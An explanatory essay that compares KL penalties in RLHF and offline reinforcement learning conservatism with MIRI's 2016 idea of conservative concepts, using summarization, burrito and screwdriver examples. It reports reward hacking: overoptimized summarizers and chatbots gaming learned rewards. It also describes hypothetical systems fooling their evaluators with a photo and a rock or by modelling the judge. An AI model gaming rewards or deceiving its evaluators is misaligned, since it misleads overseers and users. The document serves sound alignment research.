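# KL penalties and offline-RL conservatism as versions of conservative concepts

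## Learned rewards, reference policies and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A slightly wrong score causes problems, because training pushes toward whatever scores highest, including cases that no designer had in mind. In 2016, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, proposed that a system should learn its goal as a *conservative concept*, a category narrow enough to exclude strange cases. Machine learning practitioners later adopted other remedies, which keep the system's behaviour close to familiar examples without changing its goal. The best known are a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, common in training language models, and several kinds of conservatism in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recorded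 data.

A program that writes summaries is enough to introduce most of the terms.

### Training a summarizer on human judgments

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. If the prompt is a long Reddit post, the policy gives a probability to every possible summary of that post, and running the model draws one of them. The *reward* is a number that depends on both the post and the summary.

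Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) instead learned the reward from people's choices between summaries. Their procedure is an early and clear example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became widely known through ChatGPT.

The team started with a language model that could already predict the next word in ordinary text. They then trained it to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. This produces a competent summarizer, but the training objective doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and an unlucky choice of synonym, and it pulls the model toward the bad summaries in the dataset as well as the good ones.

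Next, hired labellers picked the better of two summaries of the same post. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. They are noisy. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The team then fitted a *reward model* to the choices. This is a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for post $x$ and summary $y$. The model turns a difference between two scores into a prediction about which summary a person would pick:

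$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either one. If one summary scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person picks it is about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises that to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

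In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the summarizer writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The team also kept a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the summarizer drifted away from it. The frozen copy is the *reference policy*, the fixed policy that training stays close to. A reference policy is usually the model from before reinforcement learning.

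Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty toward a reference policy.

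### Where a reward model stops being reliable

Training optimizes a score called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers care about, here the quality of the summary as a careful reader would judge it. The reward model connects the two only through the comparisons it was fitted to. Those comparisons don't determine the score of a summary unlike any of them, so that score is right only if the patterns that held for ordinary summaries happen to hold for this one.

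How often a metric agrees with human labellers can depend on which policy wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured this for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward models did better on the second kind of pair, at 62%, though that is still not far above chance.

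Optimization makes such errors matter more than their average size would suggest. Suppose a reward model overrates some strange summaries and underrates others, so that the errors cancel out. Training raises the probability of the strange summaries with the highest scores, which are disproportionately the overrated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as the reason for having a reference policy. It argues that without one, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

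Some weaknesses in a learned reward can be found before a policy is trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training on that score favours padding, and the trained summarizers did write longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced their advantage by about 5 percentage points.

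Other weaknesses surface only after release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where the user had not selected that personality.

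A quirk like that is mostly harmless. *Overoptimization*, in which further gains in proxy reward come with a fall in true reward, is more serious. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. As Lambert points out, an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy no longer tracks what people wanted.

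Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimized an earlier version of their reward model. They trained policies against it, varying the strength of the penalty, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a flatmate's rent, had nearly the same form, with somebody stubbornly doing something, three question marks, and a misspelt plea for help at the end. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, which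 suggests that the reward model had learned something about covering the content but gave no useful guidance on kinds of prose that labellers had never judged.

The problem persists in better models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the reward came from lists of grading criteria. The measure of true quality peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising.

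### KL divergence

To penalize drift from a reference policy, designers need a number for how far a policy has drifted. The usual choice is the *KL divergence*: the average, over one policy's own outputs, of the log ratio between its probabilities and another policy's. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a given prompt $x$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

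With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*.

Imagine a post with only two possible summaries, a plain one and a strange one. The reference policy writes the plain one 90% of the time and the strange one 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the policy writes each of them half the time. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats.}$$

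The first term is negative because the plain summary has become less likely. The second outweighs it because the strange summary is now five times as likely. If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero. If it wrote only the strange summary, the divergence would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy had also given that summary zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

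The KL divergence depends on the order of the policies. Averaging over the reference policy's outputs instead gives 0.368 nats in the same example. RLHF averages over the trained policy's outputs, so the penalty is large when training puts substantial probability on something the reference policy would rarely write. The divergence also does not reflect quality. A policy that always wrote the plain summary would be 0.105 nats from the reference, even though dropping the strange one is presumably an improvement.

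Real summaries are dozens of words long, and the log ratios add up from word to word. The gymnastics summary came from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. In geometric average, this policy's summaries were more than $10^{108}$ times as likely under it as under the reference policy, so sampling from the reference policy would, in practice, never produce one.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

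In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system gathers experience by trying actions with its latest policy and observing the results. *Offline reinforcement learning*, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, means learning the best possible policy from a static dataset, without gathering more experience. Each record in the dataset holds a situation, the action taken, the reward, and the situation that followed. This is useful in medicine, where hospitals have long records of treatments and outcomes but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

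The policy that produced the data is the *behaviour policy*. In the hospital it is the doctors' own practice. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes that elsewhere it may be a simple heuristic, a human operator or an earlier learned policy. It plays much the same role as the reference policy in RLHF, except that the learner may have only the behaviour policy's recorded choices and not its probabilities.

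Treatment also differs from summarizing in that one decision leads to another. A dose today changes the patient's condition tomorrow, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do. Many methods therefore estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s, a)$ is the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following a given policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A common way to learn Q-values is to work backwards. If an action brought reward $r$ and led to situation $s'$, the training target for its Q-value is

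$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

The problem comes from taking the maximum over estimated Q-values. Suppose the records for a given condition contain two doses of a drug, with true values of 5 and 4, and both estimates are accurate. A third dose has a true value of 1, but no doctor ever gave it, and the neural network that estimates Q-values puts its value at 8. The maximum is then 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no immediate reward, the target for the preceding decision becomes 7.92 instead of 4.95, and the error then spreads to earlier decisions. An online system would try the third dose, see the poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline system can't try it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that training a policy to maximize Q-values can therefore steer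 it toward actions outside the data whose estimated values are too high.

Mistakes can also compound once the policy is in use, because one early mistake can take it into situations that the data never covered, where its training may not help. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that is trained on the optimal action for each recorded situation and errs in those situations at a small rate $\epsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy can also be trained on the optimal actions for situations it reaches itself, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake.

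Copying the behaviour policy exactly would avoid the worst of this, but the aim is to do better than the recorded behaviour, so offline methods compromise. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) distinguishes methods that keep the policy near actions the data support from methods that change the value estimates to discourage unsupported actions.

The error enters at different points in the two settings. Offline reinforcement learning usually treats the recorded rewards as correct and goes wrong in estimating what untried actions would lead to. An RLHF summarizer can write any number of new summaries and get a score for each, but the scores come from a model fitted to a limited set of human judgments. In both cases, training maximizes a learned estimate that is reliable mainly near its data, and this tends to move the policy away from that data. Practitioners in both fields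 responded by limiting how far the policy could move or by lowering the estimated value of options far from the data. The researchers of 2016 had wanted something that sounds similar, a goal learned so narrowly that strange cases would not count as achieving it. Does keeping a policy near familiar behaviour achieve what they wanted?

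## What a conservative concept was meant to do

The proposal comes from two 2016 texts by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the first, *Conservative concept boundary*, for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Later that year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, included conservative concepts among its eight research topics.

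Both texts concern a system that learns a category from labelled examples and then makes something that belongs to it. Yudkowsky defines a conservative concept as a category that is simple but includes as few instances as possible. The problem arises when the system makes things. A spam filter only sorts the mail that arrives, but a system that makes things chooses its own cases from a much wider range than anybody labelled, and it may have reasons, such as cost, to choose odd ones.

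### Four rules for seven numbers

Yudkowsky's first example is a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Four different rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits | New numbers it admits |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
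| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

The simplest rule, "all odd numbers", also includes −1 and $9^{999}$, which are odd but otherwise nothing like 3 or 19. A list of the given answers includes nothing new and is no simpler than the answers themselves. Arbital describes the range of odd numbers as simple and conservative, and the primes as slightly more complicated and more conservative.

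Neither text gives a formula, but the trade-off is easy to write down. Among the rules $R$ that fit the labels, choose the one that minimizes

$$C(R) + \mu V(R)$$

where $C(R)$ is the length of the rule's description, $V(R)$ is the number of things it admits, and $\mu$ sets how much narrowness matters. With $\mu = 0$, only simplicity counts and "all odd numbers" wins. Any positive $\mu$ eliminates that rule, because it admits infinitely many numbers, and a very large $\mu$ favours the bare list. For a middle rule to win, somebody has to choose a middling $\mu$, and the labels give no help with that. $V$ is also hard to define outside arithmetic. It isn't obvious how to count possible burritos, or whether two that differ by a grain of rice should count separately.

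A narrow rule will sometimes be wrong. If the person was thinking of odd numbers below 100, both middle rules wrongly reject 21. In the 2016 MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said that a conservative system might turn down some perfectly good sandwiches, but that this is less risky than accepting a toxic one.

### Burritos, screwdrivers and smiles

Taylor and colleagues take their explanation of the danger from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system optimizes a function of many variables, and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. That is harmful when people care about one of those other variables.

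Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and the simplest rule that separates them depends only on the handle and the tip. That rule doesn't restrict size, so the system may make tiny screwdrivers if they are cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest possible rule also fails, because it admits only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The system can't duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it can't make screwdrivers at all. The designers want a new and fairly average screwdriver.

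The burrito example adds the hidden danger of poison. The system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If it looks for the simplest rule that fits the examples, it has no reason to add "and not poisonous" unless one of the counterexamples was a poisoned burrito. The designers could add one laced with botulinum toxin, but the system might then learn to avoid botulinum and still allow ricin. If they add ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine. To make the simplest rule safe, they would have to think of every way a burrito can kill someone.

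Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative concept would use the positive examples to exclude some dangers that nobody had listed. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a rule that stays close to them could exclude other poisons while still allowing a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the others. This depends on which features the rule restricts, since a rule that is strict about size and filling could still allow trace chemicals.

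A conservative concept can also work as intended and still leave the AI with a bad goal. Arbital describes a very early alignment proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A powerful system with the simplest concept of a smile might convert all the matter it could reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than real smiles. With a conservative concept, it might accept only smiles attached to actual human heads experiencing pleasure. If it also preferred familiar methods, it might produce those smiles with heroin instead of inventing a new drug. Yudkowsky considered this closer to the intended goal than molecular smileys, but he didn't call it a solution and saw conservatism as one safety measure among several.

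### Causes instead of images

A poisonous burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so no boundary drawn around photographs, however tight, can separate them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the system to draw the boundary around its model of whatever caused the images, so that the category would contain burritos rather than pictures of them.

Taylor and colleagues set this difficulty aside in their screwdriver example by assuming that the system has detailed 3D scans. They treat it as a separate research topic, using the example of a system that should put a sandwich in a room. The system learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is present. It could satisfy all three by putting a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person. The training data do not distinguish this from making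 a sandwich.

Their tentative remedy is to start with a state of the world $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich, and to score any other state $S$ by its similarity to $G$:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert$$

Here $\phi$ summarizes a state in a small number of features. The system chooses features that help it predict what it would observe after various actions. The printed photograph then has different features from a sandwich, because moving the camera would reveal that it is a photograph.

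The remedy can fail if the system can connect its own sensors to a simulation, because a good enough simulation would make every future observation match those from a room with a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring that features change slowly over time. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could still look around and find no sandwich, so its features should be far from those of the sandwich state. Because they can only change slowly, they should still be far from them just after it enters. Taylor and colleagues thought this idea worth exploring but had neither formalized nor tested it.

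### Conservative planning

Yudkowsky's second idea, *conservative planning*, applies the same preference to methods, because an ordinary burrito can still come from an alarming process. Other things being equal, the system should buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build nanomachines that assemble a burrito, because the first plan is more like the way people usually make burritos or plans the user has already approved. In a game where the example players only run on the ground, a conservative plan for moving a box across the room would stay on the ground even if the agent could fly.

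A conservative concept was meant to provide a second defence when another safety measure fails. Suppose a system is penalised for large side effects, but a loophole in the penalty lets it plan to turn everything within reach into pink cars. That plan probably includes steps such as taking stars apart for material, which are unusual enough for a conservative planner to avoid.

Sometimes the unusual plan is better. For example, the nanomachine might make a burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could. For such cases, Arbital proposes that the system flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it before acting. The problem therefore has two versions. In one, the system looks for plans with few or no unusual steps, and in the other, it may propose any plan but has to report the unusual steps.

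Checking has limits because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect, as Taylor and colleagues point out in their discussion of human oversight. Their example is a novel-writing system that secretly plagiarizes.

Yudkowsky was also unsure that the boundary would hold. If designers rely on conservatism to stop a powerful optimizer, the optimizer will in effect search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative". Even a simple, narrow category might include a few dangerous things, and a system looking for the cheapest or most numerous instance could select one of them. He considered treating an object as exceptional if it was the only conservative instance with the special property the search was looking for. But every planned event is special in at least one way, since the system planned it.

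Taylor and colleagues apply the same standard to their whole agenda. A solution has to work for systems much more capable than those of 2016, and one that depends on a system not finding a certain strategy isn't good enough in the long run. They discuss conservative concepts, which change what counts as success, separately from "mild optimization", which limits the optimizer itself. Mild optimization includes quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution.

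### Candidate techniques in 2016

Taylor and colleagues went through the machine learning methods that seemed most likely to produce conservative concepts, and found a problem with each.

The naive method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, and then make whatever it most confidently labels positive. Classifiers have *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause confident mistakes. In a demonstration by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a classifier recognized a photograph of a panda with 57% confidence, but labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the image. A system searching for the most gibbon-like image could end up with an altered photograph of a panda. Designers can add such cases to the training set with correct labels, but people may find weird objects hard to label, and many models trained this way still have other adversarial examples.

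*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that the person is roughly maximizing it. Taylor and colleagues expected naive versions to learn a simple boundary between good and bad cases, as a classifier does, so that maximizing the learned reward would again lead to edge cases.

In *generative adversarial* training, one network makes objects and another tries to tell them apart from real examples. This seems closer to the aim, since it penalizes anything atypical that the second network can detect. But detecting a difference can be much easier than removing it. If the system can't match the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, the detector can identify every screwdriver it makes as fake. A detector can also be too weak. In MIRI's talk, Taylor warned that an imitator smarter than its detector could hide strange features in its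 work.

One way around the paint problem is *dimensionality reduction*, which compresses each example into a few important features. The system would then make objects that resemble the examples only in those features, which might not include paint. But the compressor is also a learned model, and if it is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, it may have its own adversarial examples, strange objects whose compressed features match those of an ordinary screwdriver. The team thought anomaly detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, might help, and proposed combining the two methods and looking for cases where the combination failed.

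The last suggestion is to define the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. It draws on "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and gives an answer only when they agree to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous, and a person can supply the label. Under the right conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and asks for help only a limited number of times.

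The number game shows how much this depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. If it considers only the first three rules, they all agree on the primes from 3 to 19, so it accepts 7, 11 and 17. They disagree about 9 and 21, so it asks. If the bare list is added as a fourth hypothesis, the rules no longer agree on any new positive number, and the learner has to ask about 7 as well. Deciding which hypotheses to include therefore involves the same choice between simple and small rules.

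KWIK learning also had practical limits in 2016. Efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees required one of the hypotheses to be correct. Neither condition looked likely to hold for a system with a rich model of the world. Taylor and colleagues also doubted whether conservative concepts were a *natural kind*, a category with real unity. People's intuitions about being conservative might not match any single thing between the simplest rule and the smallest.

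### Objections in the comments

Readers of the Arbital page asked whether the idea was new. One of them, probably Eric Rogstad, wondered if a conservative concept was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives, meaning things it wrongly accepts. Another commenter, crediting "Eric and EY", turned this into a formula:

$$\text{loss} = 100(1-\lambda)\,\text{FP} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{FN} + \lambda\,\text{complexity}$$

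FP is the false positive rate and FN is the false negative rate, where a false negative is something the classifier wrongly rejects. The formula weights false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on simplicity.

Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description lacks a method for doing it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, and then the system lacks the information to work out what they meant. Its best option in that case is to stay very close to the positive examples.

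The number game supports his point. All four rules label all seven numbers correctly, so FP and FN are zero for each and only the complexity term separates them. "All odd numbers" is selected because it is the simplest, and that would remain true if the factor on false positives were a million instead of 100. A large penalty on false positives matters only when the training data include a negative example that the rule would otherwise accept, and the burrito data included no labelled poisoned burrito.

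The commenter who gave the formula allowed that there might be more to the proposal, and thought the difference would come from detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning. Rogstad, in *All of Eric Rogstad's Comments + Replies*, also suggests that classifiers trained on adversarial examples may already be learning more conservative boundaries. That may be partly right, but some adversarial examples still fool these classifiers, which is what worried Taylor and colleagues.

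Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, proposed instead that the system hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this would avoid extremes. If the positive examples were fresh and some of the negative ones were stale, the most probable burrito might be one with every trace of staleness removed, far fresher than any real burrito.

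An example with invented numbers shows when that would happen. Suppose an ordinary fresh burrito has a 90% chance of counting as a burrito under every hypothesis. An ultra-fresh one has a 99% chance under the hypothesis "fresher is better" and no chance under the hypothesis "no fresher than the examples". If the second hypothesis has a 5% probability, the ultra-fresh burrito's overall chance is about 94%, so the system chooses it. If that probability is 20%, the chance falls to about 79% and the system chooses the ordinary burrito. Christiano's method is conservative here only if the system considers the cautious hypothesis and gives it a probability above about 9%. Yudkowsky granted that a system with enough imagination might turn out conservative this way, but suspected that building in conservatism directly would be easier for systems not far above human ability. He also worried that a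 system might model the human judge and produce a weird object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito.

In a second comment three days later, Christiano (2016) questioned whether designers needed to work on conservatism at all. He argued that if "burrito" means whatever some actual evaluation process would accept, given enough time, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will earn a high reward by making definite burritos. It therefore already has an incentive to be cautious. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judge that knew about every poison.

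Christiano answered that it depended on how powerful the judge had to be. If the judge needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos, the problem looked manageable. A judge that evaluates 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the producer's resources on each one and still use half as much overall. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He called finding a strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach.

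The reward model in RLHF is a much weaker judge than the one Christiano had in mind. The overoptimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues produced are a small example of the outputs Yudkowsky feared, which score highly but aren't what people want. A good enough judge might make conservative concepts unnecessary, but learned rewards aren't good enough yet, so the original proposal is still useful.

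### Five requirements

The two texts and Yudkowsky's replies imply five requirements for any method that is meant to do this job:

1. It excludes atypical cases, including harmful ones that nobody thought to label.
2. It admits new ordinary cases, such as the sixth burrito.
3. It applies to things in the world, not to records of them.
4. It holds under strong optimization, when a capable system is searching for the best-scoring case that the boundary allows.
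5. It flags unclear cases, so that a person can decide before the system acts.

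## The KL penalty toward a reference model

The KL penalty leaves the learned reward as it is and charges the policy for moving away from the reference. For a prompt $x$, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that diverges by 10 nats has to gain more than 1 point of average reward to score higher on the objective than the reference does. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula, which shows what the penalty can and can't prevent.

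### Deriving the best policy

First write both terms as a single average over the policy's own responses, leaving out the prompt to save space:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

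This is almost a KL divergence, but the denominators don't add up to 1 across all responses, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each one by their total, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

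Suppose again that the reference policy writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a strange one 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the strange one 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.455$, the ratio of the strange summary's probability to the plain one's grows by a factor of $e^{1/0.455} \approx 9$, so the best policy writes each summary half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the strange one 99.96% of the time. The best policy approaches the reference policy as $\beta$ grows very large, and puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response as $\beta$ falls toward zero.

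Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ cancels when we compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF's two-stage procedure, uses this result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO starts from the same optimal policy and fits the language model directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. What the formula implies about the KL penalty therefore also applies to DPO's target.

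### Charging the penalty token by token

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already generated. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations estimate the divergence from samples. In the code Lambert gives, the model in training generates a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the estimate is the difference between the summed log-probabilities.

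If the trained policy writes a token that it gives a probability of 50% and the reference gives 10%, the penalty is $\beta \ln 5$, or about $1.61\beta$. If training has halved a token's probability and the policy writes it anyway, the penalty is about $-0.69\beta$, which increases its reward. Although the penalty on a single token can be negative, its expected value under the policy can't be. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer with a reward model that scored only finished summaries, whereas a penalty of this form can give the policy a signal at every token.

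### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule also multiplies a distribution by a factor and rescales it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the whole method should be understood this way, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 20% chance of being inoffensive has its reference probability multiplied by 0.2 before rescaling. They also derive the objective in the other direction, starting with the problem of inferring which texts a good model would produce, approximating the answer with a language model, and arriving at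 expected reward minus the KL penalty.

The Bayesian reading explains why practitioners want a penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that nobody wants a language model that can write only one text, even the best one.

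It also gives $\beta$ a meaning. In the reward model from the summarization example, the difference in reward between two summaries is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by these preference odds once. At $\beta = 0.25$, it multiplies by them four times, as if four independent judges had given the same verdict. There is only one reward model, so using a small $\beta$ counts its output as much stronger evidence than it is.

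Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is little help in choosing $\beta$. They also accept that the reward model can be wrong, in which case the Bayesian update will incorporate its errors.

### From control theory to language models

The KL penalty is older than RLHF. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) traces KL-penalized control to work Emanuel Todorov began publishing in 2006 on decision problems that are easier to solve when departures from a default behaviour incur a KL penalty.

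In *Sequence Tutor: Conservative Fine-Tuning of Sequence Generation Models with KL-control* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference. After reinforcement learning, the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost zero. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

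The team used the penalty to keep what the network had learned from real songs, because their rules only partly described good music. They also used it because it rewards *entropy*, the spread of a policy's choices, which keeps the melodies varied. "Conservative" here means careful about overwriting what the network has already learned.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots offline on 14,232 recorded pairs of user input and bot response. The reward combined signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. A bot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the maximum length, with lines like "where did you say to me?" Bots trained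 with the penalty wrote plausible and rather cheerful sentences. Users rated the bots on five seven-point scales, and the summed ratings averaged 14.0 to 14.7 for bots trained with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for those trained without it. The gain over the pretrained model was less clear, since the reinforcement learning bots drew more positive reactions from users but no better quality ratings.

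This team also used the penalty to counter Q-learning's overestimates by steering the policy toward actions that the data probably contained. They argued that nobody knows the true reward for conversation, so maximizing a stand-in for it can make conversation worse.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then used the penalty with a reward model learned from people's choices. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize text and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They said the penalty acted as an entropy bonus and kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the story tasks, they said, it was also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

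That third purpose comes closest to a conservative concept. Nobody labelled incoherent stories as failures, so ordinary text supplied the standard, much as Yudkowsky hoped five ordinary burritos would. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave only the first two purposes, and described the second as keeping the policy from learning to write things too different from what the reward model had seen in training.

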